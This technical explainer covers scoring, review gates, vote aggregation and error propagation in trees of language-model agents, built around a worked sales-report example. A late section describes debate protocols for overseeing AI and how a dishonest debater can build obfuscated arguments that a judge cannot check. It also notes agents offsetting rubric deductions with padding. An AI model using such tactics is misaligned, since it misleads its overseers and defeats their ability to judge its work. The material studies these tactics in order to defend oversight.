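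- If every critical child scores 1 and there are no other children, the parent scores 1.

Critical children can only lower their parent's score, because their scores don't enter the mean. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to test agents that work in a web browser. If the data task and both its leaves are critical, the failed cleaning gives the data task a 0, which gives the report a 0. A failed leaf forces the report to 0 only if the leaf and every task between it and the report are marked critical. If the data task weren't critical to the report, its 0 would enter the mean, and the report would score 0.67.

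*SLR-Eval* (2026) adds a step at the leaves. The agents it tests look for flaws in design proposals for software such as Linux and suggest corrections, and its rubrics come from the projects' own expert reviews. Three models each judge every leaf criterion three times. A verdict counts as +1 if the agent's answer satisfies the criterion, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The leaf's score is the median of the nine verdicts, and each parent's score, up to the root, is the mean of its children's scores, weighted from 1 to 3.

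For the sales report, suppose the export has a weight of 2 and the cleaned orders 3, while the findings have 3 and the summary 1. At the level above, data and analysis have a weight of 3 and text has 2. If the median verdict on the cleaned orders is 0, the data task scores 2/5 = 0.4, and the root scores

(3 × 0.4 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 1) ÷ 8 = 0.775

The last column of the table shows a different report, in which the only fault is a summary that runs to two pages.

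| Rule | Refunds left in | Summary too long |
|---|---|---|
| Every child must pass | 0 | 0 |
| Mean with equal weights | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Critical data task, mean of the rest | 0 | 0.75 |
| Median verdict, then weighted mean | 0.78 | 0.94 |

### What each rule hides

A manager could use the report with the long summary but not the one with the refunds. The first two rules give both reports the same score. The weighted mean ranks them correctly but still gives the useless one 0.78. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) measures this problem with failure score retention, which is the largest share of the score a result can keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others.

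A single fault lowers the overall score less in a larger tree. In one SLR-Eval task with 70 criteria, an agent proposed making a list unchangeable, although the experts had decided that parts of it should stay changeable. This received a verdict of contradiction all nine times. The contradiction lowered the parent node's score from 0.571 to 0.357, but the whole task's score only from 0.531 to 0.525. An agent can also offset a deduction by adding material that earns credit, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out.

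Several benchmarks therefore apply a strict condition before taking the mean. *KWBench* (2026), which covers office and professional work, gives a result 0 if it fails any mandatory criterion and between 0.40 and 1 otherwise. It argues that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well written it is. In a machining task from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the shape of the part earns credit only if the tool path is free of collisions. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gives a program 0 for failing some criteria, but for failing others it only caps the score below full marks.

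Strict rules for combining verdicts don't show how close a failed task came to success. On Mind2Web 2, the best system, OpenAI Deep Research, averaged 0.54 but had a perfect score on only 28% of tasks. People averaged 0.79 and were perfect on 54% of a smaller set. In CAP, the best system depends on the measure. Comet averaged 48% and completed 6% of tasks perfectly, while Manus averaged 23% and completed 8%. The two-point difference in perfect scores is within the variation between runs, so the averages are better evidence. Xu and colleagues found that when people failed, they had typically left out one requirement in a long task. To decide whether to repair the work or split it again, a parent needs to know when only one requirement is missing.

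Requiring every leaf to pass also makes the result very sensitive to the reviewer's mistakes. Mind2Web 2's automatic judge was wrong on 7 of 720 leaf verdicts, an accuracy of 99%. But if its errors were independent, it would get every verdict right on a task with 34 leaves, the average number, only 72% of the time. A single false rejection of a critical leaf can make a perfect answer fail, whereas in a simple mean it would lower the score by one thirty-fourth.

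All four rules treat leaf verdicts as equally reliable, which they may not be. The weights reflect how important a criterion is, not how well the judge can assess it. In PentestJudge, the best judge overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 of 0.83 against a human expert's verdicts. Its F1 was 0.86 on whether the agent had reached its objectives but only 0.50 on operational security, such as whether the agent had avoided unnecessary traces. GPT-4.1 scored 0.88 on operational security.

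Judges can also count one fault twice. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, failed an agent on a criterion about avoiding repeated scans because the agent had not scanned enough. Another criterion already covered insufficient scanning, so the agent lost credit under both.

A median doesn't show how closely the verdicts were split. If four of nine verdicts accept the cleaned orders, the leaf scores 0 and the report 0.78. If five accept, both score 1. Averaging the nine verdicts would move the report only from 0.875 to 0.9. SLR-Eval's ranking of 23 agents hardly changed when the researchers used the mean instead of the median, or equal instead of unequal weights, but those scores are averages over 58 tasks. For a single result close to the boundary, either choice can determine whether the system accepts it.

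### From finished work to a running tree

Mind2Web 2, CAP and SLR-Eval all score finished answers, so no other task is waiting for the score. In a running tree, the verdict determines whether other tasks may start. Using a score of 0.78 for that requires a cutoff, and a cutoff of 0.75 would let the refunds through. The rule with critical children suits a review gate better, provided the verdict depends on the critical children and the average is only extra information. The average still helps in comparing candidates, as in SERA's bottom-up selection, or in judging how much work a repair would take.

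Under the strict rule, one permanently failed child settles the parent's result, so the system can stop that child's siblings and save the compute they would have used. If the parent takes the mean of its children's results instead, the system has to wait for the last child to finish before it knows the parent's result.

Mind2Web 2 has a related rule for steps that build on each other: if an earlier step fails, the judge skips the later ones. For example, if an agent has to find a paper and then its first author's email address, but finds the wrong paper, the judge doesn't check the address. If the sales report's three main tasks formed such a sequence, with equal weights and a score of 0 for anything skipped, the analysis and text would earn no credit after the failed cleaning, and the report would score 0.17 instead of 0.83. A review gate has much the same effect during the work, because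 the later tasks never start.

Rubric trees don't carry over directly to task trees. People or models write a rubric tree once, for a known task, to list what a finished answer must satisfy. A task tree lists pieces of work, and it changes whenever a parent splits its task again. If the new split has more leaves, a mean over all leaves gives each one less influence, even though the refunds matter as much as before. Nine judgements per criterion would also be a lot for a running tree, since the cleaning leaf alone, with its four criteria, would need 36.

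*DeliverBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage professional projects, has two rules that would work in a running tree. It excludes subtask scores from the final score and judges the finished delivery by separate criteria. It reuses an earlier verdict only if the work, the requirements and the evidence are all unchanged.

### Parts of a job and answers to one question

Robot designers have long combined results with behaviour trees, which control the order of a robot's actions. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists the main types of node:

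| Node | Succeeds when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | All children succeed | One child fails |
| Fallback | One child succeeds | All children fail |
| Parallel | At least M of N children succeed | More than N − M children fail |

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ReAcTree*, build these nodes into a tree of language-model agents for household tasks. An agent that splits its goal also chooses how to combine the results. Their parallel node takes a majority vote, which they recommend for independent subgoals such as putting several objects in different places.

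That seems to be the wrong use of a vote. If the user wants three objects moved and the agents move two, the node reports success while the third object is still in the wrong place. A majority vote over the sales report's six leaves would likewise accept the report five to one, with the refunds still in it. Every part of a job is necessary, and success on one part is no evidence about another. A vote makes sense when several agents answer the same question, such as whether the cleaned file still contains refunds, because each answer is evidence about the same fact. A fallback fits a third case, in which the children are alternative ways to reach one goal, such as getting the refunds from the order database or, if that fails, from the accounts department's records.

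Choi and colleagues' system reached the full goal in 61% of tasks on one benchmark, compared with 31% for a single ReAct agent with the same model and shared memory. The benchmark checks whether the goal was reached, so a lenient vote inside the tree can't have inflated the result. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting.

### Nine voters in three branches

When agents do answer the same question, a hierarchy can lose information between the branches and the root. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate this loss in a model where nine workers, in three branches of three, vote yes or no. Each worker is wrong with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The calculation sums probabilities over all 512 possible combinations of votes, without sampling or a language model.

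If the root receives all nine votes and follows the majority, it is wrong 1.96% of the time. Now suppose each branch reports only its own majority. A branch is wrong if at least two of its three workers are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The root is wrong if at least two of the three branches are:

3 × 0.104² × 0.896 + 0.104³ = 0.0302

The error rate rises by about half, to 3.02%, although the workers cast the same votes. The two methods disagree on 54 of the 512 possible combinations of votes. For example, suppose the first two branches have two yes votes each and the third has none. The root's verdict is yes because two of the three branches report yes, but only four of the nine workers voted for it.

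To fix this, each branch can pass up its number of yes votes. The root then adds 2 + 2 + 0 and gets only four. This always gives the same verdict as collecting all nine votes, and the root still receives three messages instead of nine.

### Which votes to check

Workers often share a source, and Krishnamaneni and Kurni's model allows for this. In 10% of cases, something misleads all the workers at once, and each is then wrong with probability 0.8. The nine-vote majority is now wrong 11.57% of the time, or 12.42% if the branches report only their majorities. Passing up vote counts still avoids that increase, but it can't correct the error that the workers share.

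Suppose the system can have a verifier decide about a quarter of the cases, and the verifier is wrong only 2% of the time. It seems natural to check the closest votes. If m is the difference between the two sides, from 1 for a vote of five to four up to 9 for a unanimous one, the probability that the majority is wrong is

0.1 + 0.8 ÷ (1 + 4ᵐ)

This falls as m grows, which means close votes do deserve the check. But the formula holds only when shared failures make workers wrong 80% of the time, as often as they are normally right. At 90%, the order changes. The table gives the probability that the majority is wrong, calculated from the model's general formula.

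| Vote | Workers 80% wrong in a shared failure | Workers 90% wrong in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6 to 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7 to 2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8 to 1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| Unanimous | 10.0% | 24.3% |

When a shared failure occurs, all nine workers are wrong with probability 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13 in the milder case and 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 in the more severe one. Correct unanimous votes don't become more common, so a larger share of unanimous votes is wrong.

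The next table shows the overall error rate for different ways of allocating the same number of checks. The best method starts with the votes where a check is expected to reduce error the most.

| Cases to check | Workers 80% wrong in a shared failure | Workers 90% wrong in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Random cases | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Closest votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
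| Largest expected gain | 7.93% | 6.73% |

In the severe case, checking close votes does worse than checking at random, because most of the checks go to six-to-three votes, which are nearly always right. The best method checks unanimous votes first, then five-to-four votes.

The verifier must not depend on the source that misled the workers. If the verifier is always wrong during a shared failure, checking everything in the milder case gives an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than checking nothing. Checking only five-to-four votes still helps a little, giving 10.39%.

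These percentages depend on assumed values, and real workers differ in skill, but the general warning fits the evidence from real models. In Shu's panel of seven, most errors occurred where at least five judges agreed. A system can't tell from the votes alone which of the two cases it is in. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest sampling cases at every margin, establishing the right answers and measuring how often the majority and the verifier are wrong.

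### What a child should report besides its verdict

Vote counts don't show whether nine workers read nine sources or one. A parent needs that information to interpret their agreement, and Krishnamaneni and Kurni advise keeping a record of where evidence came from. The same applies to parts of a job. "Accepted" doesn't tell the parent what the child relied on or what it left open. For the cleaned orders, a useful report might contain the following:

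| Content | Example | Use to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 12,400 orders in, 11,900 out; 150 duplicates, 310 refunds and 40 test orders removed | It can check the numbers against the file |
| Sources | The export and the refund list, both from 3 January | It can notice that another child used an older export |
| Doubts | 25 refunds have no order number | It can find out whether the amounts matter |
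| Deviations | The assignment didn't mention the test orders | It can approve the removal or have them put back |

The last row matters because removing the test orders breaks one of the leaf's acceptance criteria, which requires all other orders to stay in the file. With this information, the parent agent can decide whether the criterion or the work is wrong.

Current systems tend to lose subagents' doubts when combining results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) surveys ways to train teams of agents. The methods it describes for combining results use a language model's summary, which it calls "lossy and uncalibrated". None of the methods it collected explicitly models how uncertain a subagent's claims are. If the cleaning agent is unsure about 25 refunds and the parent's summary leaves this out, the grandparent receives the figure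 with no indication that it is uncertain.

*Raven* (EverMind AI, 2026) describes a system that reports in more detail. A host agent splits the user's goal among specialised agents, and a separate model call judges each finished task. The judge reads the assignment, the output and the end of the work record, and is told whether that record is complete and whether the output was cut short. If it rejects the task, it must give a category (such as a missing password, a tool failure or unusable input), state what is missing and provide supporting evidence. The host receives this along with the tasks that the rejection blocks and the number of attempts left.

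When the whole run ends, the host gets the status of every task, the location of each output file and the full text of the final outputs, up to a length limit. It can open earlier files, so it doesn't have to rely on another agent's paraphrase.

A report should also record where the verdict came from. If the judge crashes or times out, Raven by default counts a normally returned result as accomplished, so a parent that receives only "completed" can't distinguish an accepted result from one that nobody judged. Maestro Order instead treats a reviewer's crash as a rejection.

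### Verdicts kept for later assignments

Raven has an optional feature that stores what a reviewer learns about an agent, most of which is otherwise lost when the task ends. After a run, the system labels each agent's contribution as adopted, partially adopted, rejected, failed or cancelled. A fixed rule sets the label based on the status of the agent's tasks and whether later tasks used their outputs. The host then writes an assessment addressed to the agent, covering what it delivered, what went wrong and why, and what to do differently.

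The host can revise this verdict after the user's next message. Suppose a research agent delivered a survey, later agents built on it, and its label is "adopted". If the user then points out that the survey used an outdated version of a benchmark, the host can change the label to "rejected" and add an instruction to check versions. Raven stores the second verdict beside the first instead of overwriting it, and an append-only log keeps the original wording.

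Raven uses the stored verdicts at two points. Before planning, the host searches for past experience relevant to the new request, including verdicts on agents it might use. When the host assigns a task, the agent receives the most recent verdicts on its own work. Raven selects these by date, not by similarity to the new task, so a correction about benchmark versions can reach the agent even if its next assignment is on a different topic.

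The labels are weaker evidence than they sound. An agent's output is labelled "adopted" if a later task ran with it available, even if that task then failed, or if no later task depended on it. An output with an error that passes through the whole tree is therefore labelled "adopted" unless the user complains. The host's assessments can also be wrong, and because they don't expire, an unfair one may keep influencing which agent gets the work. EverMind AI leaves the feature off by default and hasn't tested whether it improves results.

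## Errors that pass review and parts that pass while the whole fails

A task tree can produce a wrong result even when every task in it was accepted. A reviewer may have accepted an error that later agents built on. Or every part may meet its criteria while the whole fails, because the split left something out or the parts don't fit together, which engineers call an integration failure. Better review of each leaf reduces accepted errors but does little about integration failures, because the leaves already meet their criteria.

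### How an accepted error changes on its way up

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted errors in a chain of four agents that writes financial analyses. A researcher takes figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks the text for consistency. Each agent sees only the previous agent's output. In the paper's example, the researcher gives a company's cost of goods as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a rise of 8.3%, the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer, which has no source documents, approves the text.

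The paper models this as a Markov process, in which an error's next state depends only on its current one. The four states are raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. By the paper's figures, the checks at the three handoffs miss 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of errors.

The main experiment planted 346 wrong numbers in answers to 140 questions and compared three arrangements.

| Where a program checks the numbers | Planted errors that survive | Reports free of planted errors |
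|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| After the last agent | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| At each of the three handoffs | 16.2% | 68.6% |

The check at the end achieved so little because it could detect errors, but no agent came after it to correct them. The difference of 2.3 points is therefore probably chance. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, but their experiment also changed whether any agent could act on the check. A reviewer at the root of a task tree, by contrast, can reject the report and have it redone.

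Errors are harder to catch in late checks. In a separate test, GPT-4o, which had no access to the correct figures, flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final text. Some of the drop may come from errors that no longer appeared in the final text.

### Where to put the gates

The gates at the handoffs compare numbers with reference values and use no language model. They flagged a correct value in only 1 of 266 interventions. A task tree has reference values for some leaves, but rarely for all of them. The export, for example, can be checked against the order database.

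The first gate detected 75.4% of the errors, and all three together detected 76.9%. Singh and Pawar therefore advise spending on the first gate before the second, and leaving out the third if money is short. But they calculate each gate's escape rate from all 346 errors, including those already removed. The next table divides each gate's detections by the errors still in the text.

| Gate | Errors still in the text | Errors detected | Share of remaining errors missed |
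|---|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 22% |
| After the analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 26% |
| After the writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 57% |

Errors are still hardest to catch in prose, but the last gate misses 57% of them, not 89.3%. The second gate also seems more useful than the totals suggest. The first gate flagged three-quarters of the errors, but 70.2% were still in the analyst's output, so the analyst apparently kept many numbers that the gate had marked as wrong. The share fell to 24.6% only after the second gate flagged most of those numbers again. The experiment did not test the first gate alone.

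These gates attach a correction and let the work through. A review gate would hold the work back, which should make the first check more effective. In the sales report, the gate belongs after the export and cleaning, before any agent calculates with the orders. For branching systems, Singh and Pawar recommend a gate wherever the results of parallel agents are combined, but they tested only the chain.

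### When later agents correct errors

Later agents sometimes correct earlier agents' errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Between one agent and the next, 35.2% of tracked claims were corrected and 19.4% weakened, while 21.3% stayed wrong and 7.3% got worse. Agents also deleted some claims and introduced errors into some that had been correct, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

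Part of the improvement may come from the choice of models. The published averages for each model match those for each position, so GPT-5.3 evidently always ran first in the main experiment and Llama 3 always ran last in the three-agent chains. Llama 3 may make fewer unsupported claims. In other runs, where GPT-5.3 ran last, the final scores were 0.326 and 0.338, well below its score of about 0.42 when it ran first. Later agents therefore probably do correct some errors.

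They had a better chance to do so than the agents in the financial chain, because they each saw the original question and all earlier answers, and a model may know from its training how photosynthesis works, whereas it can't know a company's cost of goods without the filing. Similarly, an agent adding up regional sales can't know from its training which orders customers returned.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen models in six arrangements of agents, including a chain, a hierarchy and a debate. An error in the input that all the agents share lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. An error in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. With one model, an error in the shared input lowered accuracy from 38% to 8% in a mesh of agents, and from 34% to 28% in an arrangement with rounds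 of feedback.

This supports setting a higher acceptance threshold for the export of orders, on which every other leaf depends.

The same paper predicts how far an error will spread by measuring each agent separately. The researchers run an agent with and without a planted error, then estimate how strongly a change in its input alters its output. They multiply these responses along a path to predict the effect at the end. If one agent passes on 80% of a change and the next passes on 50%, the prediction is 40%. They add the effects when several paths lead to the same agent. The full model does this for four kinds of error at once. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, against 0.47 for the best direct estimate from the input to the final output. The improvement in predicting the size of the effects was much smaller.

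### Estimating inherited risk

A parent might want to know which accepted results are most likely to contain an inherited error. IE-Prop, a method by Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, estimates this for each agent once a run has finished. It calculates the log-odds that the agent's result is wrong:

log-odds = b + sum over all senders of [(1 − r) × c + r × w]

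Here b reflects the agent's own signs of uncertainty, and r is the estimated risk that a sender's result is wrong. A trained network computes c and w from the exchange between the two agents, where c is the effect on the receiver's log-odds if the sender was right and w is the effect if the sender was wrong. The value of w is positive when the receiver adopts a wrong result, and it can be negative when the receiver notices and repairs the error.

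Suppose the agent adding up regional sales has a 10% risk based on its own evidence, a log-odds of −2.2. It used the cleaned orders without questioning them, so c = 0 and w = 3.

| Risk that the cleaned orders are wrong | Log-odds for the totals | Risk for the totals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2.2 | 10% |
| 30% | −1.3 | 21% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 55% |

The method calculates the risk for the cleaned orders from the export in the same way, so doubt about the export also affects the risk for the totals. It averages log-odds instead of probabilities to save computation when an agent has many senders. In the second row, averaging the two probabilities would give 28% instead of 21%.

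IE-Prop improves the ranking of answers by risk but doesn't make the answers more accurate. Ganguly and colleagues score the ranking by the probability that a wrong final answer gets a higher risk than a correct one, so a random ranking scores 0.5. Compared with a method that uses only the final agent's text, IE-Prop scored about 0.02 higher in chains, 0.06 higher in a shallow hierarchy and 0.07 higher in a system where every agent sees all earlier outputs. Passing risk along several steps, instead of using only the immediate sender's own uncertainty, raised the score in chains from 0.631 to 0.655.

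The gains are modest and were measured on small Qwen models. With the largest of the three models, an existing method in which a sender's error can only raise the receiver's risk did better than IE-Prop in half of the main settings. IE-Prop must also learn from runs with known correct answers. Because it needs the receiver's finished output, it can't decide whether the next task may start, but it could help choose which finished results to check again.

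The four studies cover different arrangements of agents.

| Study | Arrangement | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and Pawar | Chain of four | Planted errors left in the report |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Chains, mostly of two or three | Unsupported claims |
| Yu, Lu and colleagues | Six, including a chain and a hierarchy | Accuracy of the final answer |
| Ganguly and colleagues | Chain, shallow hierarchy, fully connected | Ranking of answers by risk |

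The hierarchies come closest to a task tree, but their structure is fixed in advance. None of the experiments lets a parent split its task again after a rejection.

### Every part passes and the report is wrong

Suppose the order database records sales in euros, while last year's published report gives them in dollars. The parent's assignments don't mention currency. One agent adds up this year's sales by region and gets 4.00 million for the northern region. Another compares this with last year's 3.96 million and reports 1% growth.

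The reviewer accepts the totals because they match the cleaned orders, and the comparison because both figures match their sources and the arithmetic is right. But at $1.10 to the euro, last year's sales were €3.6 million, so the region actually grew by 11%.

A split can also leave out part of the task. If the company's shops record their sales in a separate system and no leaf exports them, all six leaves can pass while the report covers only online orders. The product of the leaves' probabilities of being correct, 0.58 for six accepted leaves, is therefore an upper limit on the probability that the whole report is right. If one split in ten has an omission like this, that probability falls to about 0.52.

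Three kinds of check can catch such faults:

- **A check on each interface.** Every result states its currency, period and coverage, and every assignment states what it expects to receive. A program compares the two before the next task starts. Here it would find euros where the comparison needs dollars.
- **An integration task with its own criteria.** This is a leaf that waits for all the parts and tests how they fit together. One criterion could be to recalculate a region's growth from both years' orders in a single currency. In a system that promotes parents automatically, this may be the only check on the whole.
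- **A test of the parent against the original request.** A reviewer in a new session receives the user's request and the finished report, but not the list of subtasks. It looks for everything the user asked for.

They catch different faults.

| Check | Mixed currencies | Missing shop sales |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Yes, if results must state their currency | Only if they must state their coverage |
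| Integration task | Yes, if it recalculates a figure | Only if its criteria mention shops |
| Original request | Probably not, since 1% looks plausible | Yes, if the request covers all sales |

The interface check takes the least effort and comes early enough to prevent wasted work later, but it covers only properties that someone thought to declare. A parent that left the shops out of its split may also leave them out of the integration task's criteria. The test against the request doesn't depend on the parent's split, but it comes last, when a fault takes the most work to repair. The experiments on planted errors don't show how often integration failures happen, because they alter results inside a workflow that otherwise fits together.

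### A flaw that nobody can locate

Research on how people could oversee more capable AI systems has run into similar problems. In a proposed training method called debate, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question. They break the argument into smaller claims and follow one branch until they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that debate follows only one branch because the full argument, written out in steps that people can judge, may be far too long for anyone to produce.

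Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. Some dishonest debaters made only true claims that together gave a false impression. The honest debater had to choose one claim to attack, but none of them was wrong. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round about which answer the claims support better. Much like an integration task, this lets a debater challenge the connection between the parts.

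They found no remedy for another tactic, the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater splits a false claim so that one of the parts must be false, but neither debater can tell which. Suppose F is false. The debater picks some statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can split each claim again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of them false, and each looks 99.9% likely to be true.

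A judge may be unable to tell an honest argument from a dishonest one when both are long and depend on every step. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one, and an opponent can still say that the honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few. They could construct dishonest arguments of this kind, called obfuscated arguments, for all the physics questions they studied, but didn't test systematically whether other experts could find the flaws.

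One reply to the post extends the problem to trees of questions answered by AI. A split may include questions the model can't answer, and it isn't always possible to tell a bad tree of this kind from a good one without unpacking all of it.

This can happen in a task tree even when every agent is honest. Suppose the sales report's total is €200,000 higher than the payments in the company's bank account because 20 of the 11,900 cleaned orders are wrong. Everyone can see that there is an error, but a reviewer that checks 50 orders at random has only an 8% chance of finding any of the 20. If the reviewer must name a faulty order before it can reject the file, it will probably accept it.

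### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules of debate so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, answers the question and defends its answer. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states how likely each possible answer is to be right.
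2. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them, including how they depend on one another.
3. The prover chooses one subclaim and continues with it. It says whether the estimator's probability for that subclaim is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a human can judge.

The prover gains reward when it correctly identifies the direction of an error in the estimator's probabilities and loses reward when it gets the direction wrong. It gains or loses more when the error is larger.

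Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, so the whole claim fails. If the prover picks a part and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average gain of zero. To win, the prover has to show where the estimator is wrong, whereas in ordinary debate it could win because its opponent didn't know which part to attack.

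In code review, this means the author has to supply convincing tests. A reviewer who suspects a bug but can't find it may give the code a low probability of being correct, and the author must answer with evidence. The same rule would let the sales report's reviewer reject the orders until an agent explains the missing €200,000.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about idealised players. A dishonest prover can't profit on average from an obfuscated argument against a suitable estimator. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, but only by a limited factor. An honest prover can win against any estimator, provided two further conditions hold:

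- **The prover can answer every subclaim** that its way of splitting the problem might produce.
- **The argument is stable.** If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number.

Both results assume that the human judges the last claim correctly. Each split also has to have few subclaims, because the bound on the estimator's computation grows with 2³ᑫ for q subclaims. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

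The stability condition excludes arguments that small doubts can overturn. For example, the paper treats the claim "most studies of this drug find it effective" as stable when two-thirds of the studies do. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this.

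If the only available splits are unstable, the protocol rejects the prover's argument even when it is true. In the terms used for reviewers, it keeps α low by allowing a higher β. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't tell true arguments from false ones when the split is unstable.

The condition is hard for a task tree to meet. In the sales report every part is necessary, so a 1% chance of error in each of six leaves can add up to a 6% chance that the report is wrong. ρ then equals the number of parts, but the protocol takes less work than checking the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than that number. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks with depth. With ρ = 4 and a depth of five, it is 1/4,096, on a scale where the last round alone can be worth 1. A system might have trouble learning from rewards that small.

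## Testing whether review improves the final result

To decide whether to keep the sales report's reviewer, the company needs to know how often the reviewer's verdicts are right and whether the finished reports are better with review than without it. Accurate verdicts don't guarantee better reports, because agents may be unable to fix the work the reviewer rejects.

### Planting faults and sending good work

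To estimate α, testers put known faults into results and count how many of those results the reviewer accepts. If it accepts 5 of 100 faulty files, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 11.3%. The reviewer would have a 2.5% chance of accepting five or more of the files if α were 1.6%, and the same chance of accepting five or fewer if α were 11.3%.

With β = 0.9, an accepted ordinary leaf is correct with probability 0.992 at the low end of this range and 0.949 at the high end. The probability that all six leaves are correct is 95% and 73% respectively. If the reviewer accepted 50 of 1,000 faulty files, the interval would narrow to 3.7–6.5%. Even a reviewer that accepted none of 100 faulty files could have an α of up to 3.6%.

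Estimating β requires running the same test on results known to be good. Without it, a reviewer that rejects everything looks perfect. In *The More the Better?*, Liu (2026) ran both tests on 300 synthetic credit memos. Each memo had six requirements to check, for a total of 664 defects and 1,136 correct cases. Either one agent checked all six requirements, or three agents on the same model checked two each. On three of the four models, the three agents caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of the defects that came with a plausible explanation. But they raised more false alarms on all four models, and the average of their accuracy on good and bad cases differed from the single agent's by at most 2 points. They also used 2.2 to 2.4 times as many tokens.

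With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the team caught two fewer defects than the single agent and raised 15 more false alarms. In most of these false alarms, an agent objected to a sentence about a housing allowance. The sentence fell under a requirement that the agent had never seen because another agent was checking that requirement. A test using only faulty cases would have missed this problem.

Planted faults should resemble the agents' real mistakes, but Song's review experiments showed that this is hard to ensure. The reviewer should also see only the evidence it will have in use. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) hid parts of an agent's work record from verifying models. When the hidden share of the evidence in the selected part rose from about 25% to 75%, verdicts more often failed to carry over in all four combinations of model and benchmark. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on one benchmark,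 the failure rate rose from 24.3% to 31.4%. An α measured on full records may therefore be wrong for a parent that reads only summaries.

### Auditing accepted work

Another test is to check a random sample of accepted results against independent evidence, such as the order database. This estimates how often accepted results contain real faults. If 4 of 50 accepted files are wrong, the estimated error rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2% to 19.2%.

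This is the share of accepted results that are wrong, which isn't α. To estimate α, the auditors must also sample rejected results to see how many wrong ones the reviewer caught.

The share of results accepted is much easier to count but doesn't measure quality, because it rises both when the agents improve and when the reviewer becomes careless. If it rises from 69% to 83%, the share of the agents' results that are correct (p) could have risen from 0.7 to 0.9, in which case 98% of accepted results are correct. The same increase could also mean that the share of wrong results the reviewer accepts (α) has risen from 0.2 to 0.67, in which case only 76% of accepted results are correct.

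### Switching the gate off

To measure the effect on the root outcome, the company can run the same tasks with and without the gate and have someone outside the tree judge the finished work. Small samples can mislead. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, 10 succeed only with the gate and 5 succeed only without it. The gate raises the success rate by 5 percentage points in this sample, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 30% of the time. With 400 tasks and the same proportions, that probability falls to about 1%.

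Missing scores can also make a comparison misleading. In *It's Not the Size* (2026), a study of small models, a system solved 20 tasks both with and without its verification stage. Its success rate was 83.3% with verification and 90.9% without it, because two of the 24 tasks had no score in the run without verification and were left out of the percentage.

A rejection gives the agent another attempt, which may improve the result even if the verdict is worthless. A useful comparison is a reviewer that rejects the same share of results at random.

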